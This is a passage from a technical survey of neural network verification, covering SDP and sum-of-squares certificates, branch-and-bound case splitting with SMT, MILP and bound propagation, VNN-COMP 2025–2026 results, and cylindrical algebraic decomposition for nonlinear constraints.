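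Replacing 0.1 with a smaller bound γ changes the condition to λ ≥ 1/(4γ). Proving w ≤ 0.001 therefore takes a multiplier of at least 250. The bound w ≤ 0 is also true, but no multiplier proves it in this way. Claims with little margin need large coefficients, which numerical solvers handle badly.

Some polynomials are nonnegative everywhere without being sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. Programs still search for sums of squares because, as Newton and Papachristodoulou explain, testing nonnegativity directly is NP-hard, while solving the SDP takes polynomial time.

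### What products and higher degrees buy

The version of the method that needs the least computation multiplies the constraints only by constants and never multiplies two inequalities together. This is essentially the semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues applied to ReLU networks in 2018. On the running example, the best bound it proves is w ≤ 0.5.

The dual problem shows why. In it, the solver chooses averages of x, p, q and their products, as if the point (x, p, q) were random, and the constraints have to hold only on average. Let x = 1, p = 1, q = 0 half of the time, and x = −1, p = 0, q = 0 the other half. These values match the network at x = 1 but not at x = −1, where q should be 1. But q + x averages to zero, so the constraint q + x ≥ 0 holds on average, as do all the others. The average of w is 0.5, so no certificate of this type can prove a bound below 0.5.

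Multiplying inequalities together removes this false solution. The product de is 0 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, so its average is −0.5, which violates de ≥ 0. Adding de ≥ 0 and pq ≥ 0 lowers the best bound from 0.5 to 0.

The other way to strengthen the method is to raise the degree of the multipliers, which gives a sequence of SDPs called the Lasserre hierarchy. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the constraints confine the variables to a bounded region and include an explicit bound on their size, the successive bounds never get worse and converge to the true optimum. For typical problems, they reach it after finitely many steps. A property that holds with some margin therefore has a proof at some degree, even without products of inequalities.

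The theorem does not specify the degree needed. Unless NP equals coNP, this degree cannot always be low, because some true properties of ReLU networks have no short certificate of any kind. A small increase in degree can still help a lot. Newton and Papachristodoulou bounded the two outputs of a random network with eight layers of eight ReLUs. Their bounds were near-optimal with quadratic multipliers but much looser with multipliers of the lowest degree.

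### The size of the matrix

With n variables and monomials up to degree k, the Gram matrix has C(n+k, k) rows, the number of ways to choose k items from n + k.

| Variables n | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 |

Each neuron usually has its own variable, so a network with 1,000 variables is small. At k = 2, its matrix would have about 126 billion distinct entries and take up roughly a terabyte.

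A network's layered structure allows much smaller matrices. Each ReLU constraint involves only one neuron and the layer before it, so the constraints link only consecutive layers. A theorem about matrices with such patterns of zeros lets the program replace one large eigenvalue condition with several small ones, each covering a group of variables all linked to one another. Newton and Papachristodoulou show that each group is a pair of consecutive layers. A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ + 1 such groups.

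For a network with ten hidden layers of ten neurons and k = 2, a single matrix for all 100 neurons has 5,151 rows. A block for two neighbouring layers covers 20 neurons and has 231 rows. Nine such blocks, plus smaller ones for the input and output, can replace the single matrix. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of rows, the blocks can be solved over a thousand times faster.

The saving depends on the layers being narrow. With 1,000 neurons per layer, each block has 2,000 variables and about two million rows at k = 2. Splitting can also weaken the bound at a given degree, because the multipliers may no longer mix variables from distant layers. Chen and colleagues note that the bounds still converge to the true optimum as the degree rises.

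### Early results on networks

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, described each activation function by quadratic inequalities and searched for constants that combine them into a proof. Control engineers call this the S-procedure, and it is a special case of the Positivstellensatz identity. Their program, DeepSDP, also uses the fact that every neuron applies the same function. A line through any two points on the graph of ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. For neurons with inputs zᵢ and zⱼ and outputs yᵢ and yⱼ, this means

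(yᵢ − yⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≤ 0

Tests of the method used random ReLU networks with ten inputs, each allowed to vary by 0.2 in either direction. The table gives upper bounds on the network's output, averaged over 100 networks for each depth. Smaller bounds are tighter, and MILP gives the exact maximum.

| Hidden layers | MILP | DeepSDP | 2018 SDP relaxation | Linear relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
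| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | no result | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | no result | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | no result | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

At five layers, the linear relaxation's bound is almost 14 times DeepSDP's. Nobody knows how close DeepSDP's bound is to the true value at that depth, but at two layers it is already 24% too high. The linear relaxation took negligible time, while DeepSDP took 165 seconds at five layers.

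The slope constraints improved the bounds for deep networks but don't help in the running example, where the constraint becomes w² ≤ x². The false solution with average w = 0.5 satisfies this, since w² averages 0.5 and x² averages 1. The constraints also link neurons in distant layers, which destroys the block structure, and a network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou left the constraints out for these reasons.

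Chen and colleagues bounded a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. This requires the slope u of each ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs z and 0 for negative ones. They encoded the slope exactly with the constraints u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0, whereas an earlier method let u take any value from 0 to 1. The full hierarchy at k = 2 was too large because every hidden neuron depends on all the inputs, so they used k = 2 only for small groups of variables and k = 1 for the constraints that tie the groups together.

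On a trained MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, this gave a bound of 14.56 in about 3.4 hours. The basic SDP relaxation gave 17.85 in 48 minutes, and an earlier method based on linear programming ran out of memory. Sampling showed that the true constant is at least 9.69.

These Lipschitz bounds are slow to compute but reusable. If the correct label's score exceeds another label's by more than ε times the Lipschitz constant of their difference, no perturbation of size ε can make the other label score higher. Chen and colleagues used one set of bounds, valid for all possible images, to certify 98.8% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.01 and 67.6% at ε = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

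By 2022, Newton and Papachristodoulou had used the layer blocks to bound a network with ten layers of 50 sigmoid neurons, which was intractable for their earlier program without blocks. On ReLU networks with 100 layers, the earlier program exceeded the 1,000-second limit once the layers had more than two neurons, while the new one handled wider layers and scaled better than DeepSDP. Using quadratic multipliers was much slower, even with eight neurons per layer. All the weights were random, and the output of the 500-neuron network barely varied, so its tight bounds are weak evidence about trained networks.

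### Solving the SDP directly in 2026

*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) compares several SDP methods on the same trained ReLU networks. Two of the networks classify MNIST digits and have nine layers each, with 100 neurons per layer in one and 200 in the other. On the wider network, the 2018 relaxation, which uses a single large matrix, took 48,817 seconds (about 13.6 hours) per image, while a 2021 method that uses layer blocks took 906 seconds.

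Certifying robustness normally requires solving one SDP for each wrong label. Boyer and colleagues instead use one program to find the most dangerous label, with a 0-or-1 variable βⱼ for each label j and exactly one of them equal to 1. This matters most when there are many labels. On a network for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object, the older methods took 20 to 26 hours for the one image tried. The new method averaged 35 minutes per image and certified 121 of 139 images. The network had classified only those 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the allowed perturbation was just 0.001.

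Solving one SDP instead of many also leaves time for more products of inequalities, like the de ≥ 0 that the running example needs. An older method had time for only 10% of these products, while the new one used 60% to 100%. On the network with 200 neurons per layer, it certified 71 of 100 images, against 56 for the older methods. On the narrower network, it certified fewer images, 25 of 96 against 41, and took about ten times as long as the 2021 method. Part of the loss comes from a shortcut that substitutes away the stable neurons whose output always equals their input. This creates products between distant layers, which the blocks cannot represent, so the program has to replace them with looser linear bounds.

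*(DNN)^2* (2026) extends the use of products with a doubly non-negative relaxation, in which the matrix must have no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. If the variables are nonnegative quantities such as p, q, d and e, the entries represent their products, so the relaxation automatically includes de ≥ 0 and pq ≥ 0. It gave consistently tighter bounds than the standard SDP and was frequently exact.

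To save memory, that work factors the matrix as VVᵀ, where V has only two columns. This makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver can stop at a point that isn't optimal. The value it reports is therefore not a guaranteed bound, so a proof needs a separate check using the dual problem.

### Borrowing the SDP bound for larger networks

Even with blocks, a direct SDP takes minutes or hours per image. The fastest verifiers use bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and pushes them through the network layer by layer. This works well if each pixel may change by up to ε, but badly if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The allowed inputs then form a ball, and the linear bounds have to cover a box around it. In n dimensions, the corners are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, which is a factor of 28 for a 784-pixel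 image.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the ball directly in *SDP-CROWN*. They split each ReLU input into u − v, with u and v nonnegative and uv = 0, just as x = p − d with pd = 0 in the running example. They then use the SDP for a single layer to derive by hand a formula for a linear bound with one extra parameter per layer, so the verifier never has to solve an SDP.

One example is the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1. Since ReLU(t) ≤ t/2 + 1/2 for t between −1 and 1, ordinary bound propagation gives the lower bound −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. The new formula raises the constant from −1 to −0.707. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.707, the function and the new bound are both −1.414, so the constant cannot be raised further. For n neurons and a ball centred at zero, the constant can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude.

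The largest network tested, ConvLarge, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters and classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Ordinary bound propagation verified 2.5% of the test images and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%. An attack program found enough misclassifications to show that no verifier could exceed 72.5%.

However, the group had trained its networks to have small Lipschitz constants, and SDP-CROWN does much worse on ordinary networks. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how SDP-CROWN propagates the ball from layer to layer. A weight matrix turns the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If the tilted ellipsoid is very thin in some direction, the enclosure is far too large. The new method keeps the tilted shape. Doing so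 calls for an eigenvalue condition on a large matrix, which the method replaces with a stricter condition that is quick to check, essentially that each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row.

The table shows the percentage of images verified in the 2026 tests. "Attack limit" is the highest percentage any verifier could reach, and "case splitting" means the program also divides hard problems into subproblems.

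| Network | Attack limit | Linear bounds | Linear bounds, cuts and case splitting | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image and case splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, MNIST, small Lipschitz constant | 50.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, small Lipschitz constant | 72.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 98.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
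| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |

On ConvLarge, the affine-image method took under 8 seconds per image without case splitting. This is hundreds of times faster than the direct SDPs of Boyer and colleagues, but those SDPs handled separate limits on each pixel, which makes the comparison harder.

The 2025 paper could run a full SDP only on the small MLP, where it reported that the full SDP verified 53% of the images, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. But the attack in the 2026 paper shows that a verifier could correctly verify at most 50.5%, apparently on the same network and with the same perturbations. Either the tests differed in a way that neither paper mentions, or some of the images counted as verified had counterexamples. The full SDP solver used a low-rank factorisation like the one in *(DNN)^2*, so a missing dual check is one possible explanation.

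### Curved activations and failed searches

Sigmoid and tanh need a polynomial enclosure before any of this applies. Fazlyab and colleagues enclose tanh between pairs of straight lines. For any input z, tanh(z)/z lies between 0 and 1. If bound propagation has already shown that z is between 1 and 2, the ratio must lie between 0.48 and 0.76, and the condition

(y − 0.48z)(0.77z − y) ≥ 0

gives a much narrower region for y = tanh(z). The coefficients are rounded outwards to keep the enclosure valid. Raising the degree of the certificate only brings the bound closer to the worst case over the enclosure, which may be worse than anything the network can do. Closing that gap takes a tighter enclosure.

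As with any relaxation, a failed search for a certificate doesn't settle whether the property holds. The degree may be too low, the enclosure may be too loose, or the solver may have run into numerical trouble. Even a successful search returns rounded decimals, which need further work before they form an exact proof.

A failed search usually gives no counterexample either. The solver's best relaxed solution tends to be an average of several points, like the mixture of x = 1 and x = −1 above, where neither input violates the property. If the matrix of averages has rank 1, it describes a single point, which anyone can test by running the network on it. Otherwise, whether the property holds remains unknown. On the nine-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, the best SDP methods certified 41 of the 96 correctly classified images, and their results do not show which of the other 55 have a nearby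 image that the network misclassifies.

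## Case splitting with SMT, MILP and bound propagation

Case splitting could in principle settle all 55 images that the semidefinite methods left undecided. Fixing every ReLU in a network as on (its output equals its input) or off (its output is zero) makes the network a linear function. Linear programming can then decide exactly whether any input in that case violates the property. Since n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ cases, a practical method has to rule out many of them at once.

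### One split proves the running example

The running example claims that w = p − q − x never exceeds 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). Without splitting, a linear program can only enclose each ReLU. The tightest linear enclosure of p on this range is a triangle:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ (x + 1)/2

The enclosure of q is the same with −x in place of x. These conditions allow w to be as large as 0.5, at x = 0, p = 0.5 and q = 0. The real network outputs 0 at x = 0, so the violation is spurious, but the bound of 0.5 is too weak to prove the claim.

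Now split on the sign of x.

- If x ≥ 0, then p = x, so w = −q. Since q ≥ 0, w is at most 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then p = 0, so w = −q − x. Since q ≥ −x, w is again at most 0.

This proves the claim. The network's two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but one split was enough because the proof holds whether q is on or off. Larger searches save most of their work in the same way, by stopping as soon as the enclosures of the remaining neurons are tight enough to prove the claim.

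### How an SMT solver searches

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false variables and ignores arithmetic, with a theory solver, which handles arithmetic constraints but not choices between them. This scheme is called DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying search in the early 1960s. The T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic.

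Each ReLU gets a true-or-false variable for its phase. Let P mean "p is on", so that x ≥ 0 and p = x. With the claim negated to w ≥ 0.1, the search can go like this:

1. The SAT solver guesses that P is true.
2. The theory solver combines x ≥ 0 and p = x with conditions that hold in every case, such as q ≥ 0. It finds that w = −q ≤ 0, which contradicts w ≥ 0.1.
3. The theory solver reports which guesses caused the contradiction. Only P did, so the SAT solver records that P is false.
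4. The theory solver now has x ≤ 0 and p = 0. Together with q ≥ −x, these again give w ≤ 0.
5. There is no guess left to change, so the formula has no solution and the claim holds.

Learning from conflicts saves more search in a large network. Suppose the solver has fixed 40 neurons when it reaches a contradiction, which arises because neurons 3, 17 and 29 are all on. The solver records the clause "3, 17 and 29 are not all on", which rules out an eighth of all 2ⁿ combinations instead of only the current branch. If the search later turns on 3 and 17, the clause forces 29 off, so the solver doesn't have to guess its state.

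Katz, Barrett and colleagues built the 2017 solver Reluplex on the simplex method for linear programming. Simplex starts from a candidate solution and repairs its violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, then repairs them the same way. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it several times, which avoids many splits and made it practical to verify the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks.

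Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, relies more on bounds that it propagates through the layers. NeuralSAT follows the DPLL(T) scheme closely. According to its developers in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, it combines conflict learning with a theory solver that checks each partial assignment against an over-approximation of the network. They also say it needs no tuning for particular problems, unlike many of its rivals.

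### The same search as an integer program

A MILP solver splits the problem into the same cases using the variables a and b of the encoding, where a = 1 means that p is on. It first lets both variables take any value between 0 and 1 and maximises w. The maximum is again 0.5, with a = 0.5. Since a must be a whole number, the solver creates one subproblem with a = 1 and another with a = 0. The maximum of w is 0 in both, even though b can still be a fraction.

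The solver also keeps the best genuine solution it has found, which here has w = 0. Once no open subproblem has a bound above that solution's value, that value is the exact maximum. A verifier can stop sooner, when every bound is below 0.1.

MILP solvers shorten the search with cuts, which are linear inequalities that every genuine solution satisfies but some fractional ones violate. The inequality p − q ≤ x is a cut for the running example because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. It excludes the spurious point and lowers the first bound from 0.5 to 0, so no branching is needed. A cut can also express a learned clause. If a₃, a₁₇ and a₂₉ are the variables for the three neurons above, the clause becomes a₃ + a₁₇ + a₂₉ ≤ 2.

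Partial MILP keeps the integer constraint for only some of the neurons and relaxes it for the rest. In the running example, keeping it for a is enough. The method is sound whichever neurons one picks, because relaxing a variable only adds solutions. The difficulty is identifying the neurons whose relaxation would loosen the bound most.

### Bounding thousands of cases at once

The verifier α,β-CROWN avoids exact linear programming for most subproblems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic loop. The verifier computes a linear bound on the output over a region and discards the region if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again.

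For the running example, the program can bound p from above by x/2 + 1/2. It can bound q from below by −αx, where α is any number from 0 to 1. Substituting both gives

w ≤ (x/2 + 1/2) + αx − x = (α − 1/2)x + 1/2

The maximum of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is 1/2 + |α − 1/2|. This is 1 if α is 0 or 1, and 0.5 if α = 1/2, which matches the linear program's result. The α in the tool's name stands for slopes like this one, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent. Every α in the range gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop tuning at any time, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

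The β accounts for splits. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the bound in one case is w ≤ x, and the split that created this case requires x ≤ 0. Maximising x over the whole interval ignores the split and gives a bound of 1. Since −x is nonnegative in this case, w ≤ x + β(−x) also holds for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 lowers the bound to 0. The program gives each split its own multiplier and tunes it along with the slopes.

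These computations are mostly matrix multiplications, with the same steps for every case, so they suit graphics processors (GPUs). Li and colleagues say that a GPU can process tens of thousands of subregions at once, and that SMT and MILP methods scale worse partly because they make little use of GPUs. For given bounds on the hidden neurons, the propagated bound is never tighter than the exact linear program's, so α,β-CROWN may have to split more often. It is still usually faster overall because each split takes so little time.

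A verifier can split the input region instead of a neuron. Suppose x in the running example ranges from −1 to 2, and the program keeps halving the interval that contains 0. The bound on w there falls from 0.67 to 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, so three splits prove w ≤ 0.1. Halving never proves w ≤ 0, because no midpoint is exactly 0, but a single split on p proves it. Splitting the input works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Images have too many pixels for this, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

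### What NP-completeness predicts

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Case splitting shows that the problem is in NP, because one linear program can confirm a violation in polynomial time given the right phase for every neuron. The problem is also as hard as any in NP, because one can encode Boolean satisfiability problems as ReLU networks.

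Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. One such encoding uses an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. The clause "A or B or not C" fails only when A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 in that case and 0 for all other combinations of 0s and 1s. The first output adds up these terms over all clauses, so it is 0 exactly when the formula is true. To exclude inputs like 0.5, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x. This expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Any verifier that can find an input with both outputs at 0 can solve the formula.

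Unless P equals NP, no verifier can therefore run in polynomial time on every ReLU network. But we can infer little from the theorem about how hard a particular network is to verify, and four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles.

Networks can be easier to verify than the worst case, partly because most combinations of phases are impossible. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons and only five inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. The first layer therefore has at most that many possible patterns, out of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. Propagated bounds then rule out many of these patterns together.

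The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference. α,β-CROWN solved most queries in under three seconds, but needed 12.9 seconds for one that several other tools could not solve within the limit.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 properties.

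Faster linear programming would not remove the exponential worst case. Each linear subproblem can already be solved in polynomial time, and a better algorithm would reduce the time per subproblem but not the number of subproblems.

### Results from the competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A timeout scores zero, and speed earns no bonus. The organisers rescale the points to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

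The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum scores were 1,600 and 2,400. The 2026 track had 3,373 queries. The table shows the results of selected tools.

| Tool | 2025 score | 2025 queries solved | 2026 score | 2026 queries solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | not entered | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
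| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 665.3 | 1,551 |

NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth place in large part because of the penalty for wrong answers. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it solved 963 of 1,080 queries but scored zero because it got some others wrong.

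Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on one design, branch and bound with linear bounds propagated on a GPU. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, fits this pattern. It combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, MILP and a branch-and-bound solver on the GPU. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It scored within 3% of the winner and gave no wrong answers in the main track. The design is evidently understood well enough for a small team with an AI tool to reproduce it quickly.

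Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline that never splits, so its results indicate roughly how much splitting contributes. It first searches for a violation by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with propagated bounds. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while the best tools proved all of them. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of 121, so splitting was hardly necessary there.

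Over the whole track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This gap exaggerates the value of splitting for typical queries, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed queries that simple bound propagation could prove.

### Shortening the search

Verification often involves a series of related queries. For example, an engineer may test many values of ε to find how far an image can be perturbed without being misclassified. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses clauses learned in one query in later ones. This is sound if the network stays the same and the later query adds no new inputs or bad outputs. If no misclassified image within ε = 0.1 turns on neurons 3, 17 and 29 together, then none within ε = 0.05 does. A clause learned at 0.05 may not hold at 0.1, so it can't be reused there.

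An extension to Marabou uses a SAT solver to check each partial assignment against saved clauses and work out which phases those clauses force. It made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on three tasks: finding the largest safe perturbation, splitting the input region, and finding a smallest set of input features that fixes the prediction.

Choosing better splits also saves time. Lookahead branching computes the bounds that splitting on each of several candidate neurons would give, then splits on the neuron with the best bounds. If one side of a trial split is impossible, the neuron must be in the other phase. Marabou and α,β-CROWN now include lookahead, which let them solve up to 57% more queries in tests.

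Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, instead shrink each region before splitting it. In the running example, setting α = 1 gives w ≤ x/2 + 1/2. A violation needs w above 0.1, so it can only occur where x > −0.8. Setting α = 0 likewise shows that x must be below 0.8. The program can discard the ends of the interval and compute tighter bounds on what remains. After four rounds, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and the bound falls to 0.1, which proves the claim without splitting. The α,β-CROWN team told the 2025 organisers that clipping reduced the problem size and running time by over 50% on stability checks for learned controllers.

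Some tools also combine branch and bound with MILP. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass tight bounds on the hidden neurons to a MILP solver, which then has fewer undecided neurons to branch on. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver.

### When the property is false

A case search that finds a violation returns an actual input, which a failed search for a sum-of-squares certificate usually does not. To see how, change the running example to

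w = ReLU(x) − 0.8·ReLU(−x) − x

The claim w ≤ 0.1 is now false. The first linear relaxation still has its maximum of 0.5 at x = 0, but the network outputs 0 there, so this is not a counterexample. After a split on the sign of x, the linear program for x ≤ 0 has its maximum of 0.2 at x = −1. The network also outputs 0.2 there, so x = −1 is a real counterexample, which an engineer can inspect or add to the training data.

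Most tools attack the network before they begin the search, and attacks find most of the counterexamples. SuperSimple, which finds counterexamples only by attack, found 1,007 in the 2026 main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. But attacks can miss many counterexamples. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains some that were deliberately hidden from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of these, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, which may have helped its tool.

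### Where case splitting strains

The search slows down when many neurons stay undecided, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative within the region. At worst, each one doubles the number of cases. A network can have more undecided neurons than necessary, because replacing any quantity z with ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), as in the running example, doesn't change what the network computes. The program Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into undecided ones. The two best tools in 2026 solved all 120 queries in the Relusplitter benchmark, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94.

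Even the best tools leave some queries undecided on networks trained to be verifiable. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and it timed out on 2,994 (5%). For CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% of queries for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. With ε = 8/255, the rate was only 1.3% for both. Training against larger perturbations probably leaves fewer neurons undecided, but the ε = 8/255 networks classified only about 57% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with about 84% for the ε = 2/255 networks. In the competition, the best tool solved 38 of 60 queries from this collection, in a sample that Kaulen had weighted towards hard cases.

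Bound propagation yields little information for some activation functions. One benchmark has traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output −1 or 1, depending on the sign of their input. If the bounds on an input don't determine its sign, the output can only be bounded between −1 and 1. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

No finite number of splits makes a product xy linear, whereas fixing the phase of a ReLU makes it exactly linear. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the tightest linear bounds allow xy to be anything from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, an error of up to 1. Halving both ranges creates four smaller squares and reduces the largest error to 0.25. Further splitting can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, which is enough for a claim that holds with some margin, but the number of squares grows quickly, and more variables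 require many more pieces.

The attention layers of transformers contain products, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries on the small vision transformers unsolved. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 properties as proved. I would treat that result with caution, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark also excludes most queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect.

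The method can still work when a model contains products. On a benchmark of power grid models, which includes squares, sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 queries. The properties in this benchmark allow some tolerance. If a claim about products holds with no margin, splitting may never finish, and proving the claim requires a solver that can reason about the polynomials exactly.

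## Computer algebra inside SMT solvers for non-linear arithmetic

Products of variables appear when a network controls a machine. For example, a car approaching the one ahead at relative speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate B, needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, so any rule about safe distances contains the square of v. The VNN-LIB language that Cordeiro and colleagues described in 2025 could not express such a rule, because it is a subset of linear arithmetic. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) also found that safety conditions for controllers often contain polynomials, while the efficient network verifiers accept only linear constraints.

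General-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 accept products of variables. They still split a problem into cases and learn from conflicts, but linear programming alone is no longer enough to check the arithmetic. That check also requires polynomial algebra, which is where SMT solving and computer algebra overlap.

### Removing one variable at a time

In 1951, Alfred Tarski published a proof that an algorithm can decide every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, including statements with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives the modern form of the result. The key is that one can always remove a quantifier. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" means the same as b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x.

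Tarski's procedure is far too slow to use. George Collins published a faster one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), in 1975. CAD divides space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so checking one sample point in each cell determines whether the formula holds throughout that cell.

Take a classifier with two inputs that changes its label wherever x + y ≥ 1.5, and suppose that an attacker may move the input from (0, 0) by a distance of up to 1. A violation satisfies

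x² + y² ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 1.5

No solution exists, because the line x + y = 1.5 is about 1.06 from the origin. CAD determines this in three stages.

1. **Projection.** The program looks for values of x at which the picture above x can change. The circle equation, read as an equation in y, gains or loses roots where its discriminant 4(1 − x²) is zero, so at x = −1 and x = 1. The circle and the line cross where their resultant is zero. Substituting y = 1.5 − x into the circle equation gives this polynomial, 2x² − 3x + 1.25, which has no real roots.
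2. **Sample points.** The two values −1 and 1 divide the x-axis into five cells, and the program picks one x from each.
3. **Lifting.** For each chosen x, the program finds where the vertical line above it meets the circle and the sloping line. With k such points, the vertical line falls into 2k + 1 cells.

| Cell on the x-axis | Sample | Circle at y = | Line at y = | Cells above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
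| x < −1 | −2 | none | 3.5 | 3 |
| x = −1 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| −1 < x < 1 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 1.5 | 7 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| x > 1 | 2 | none | −0.5 | 3 |

None of the 23 cells satisfies both conditions, so the classifier is robust. With a threshold of 1 instead of 1.5, the resultant would be 2x(x − 1), and lifting the sample x = 0 would give the counterexample (0, 1).

The samples stay exact even when they are irrational. A computer algebra program stores √2 as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2" and computes with that description.

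### Building fewer cells

A complete cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) determines the signs of its polynomials over the whole space, which is usually much more information than verification requires. NLSAT, Z3's procedure for non-linear real arithmetic, guesses values for the variables and builds cells only where a guess fails.

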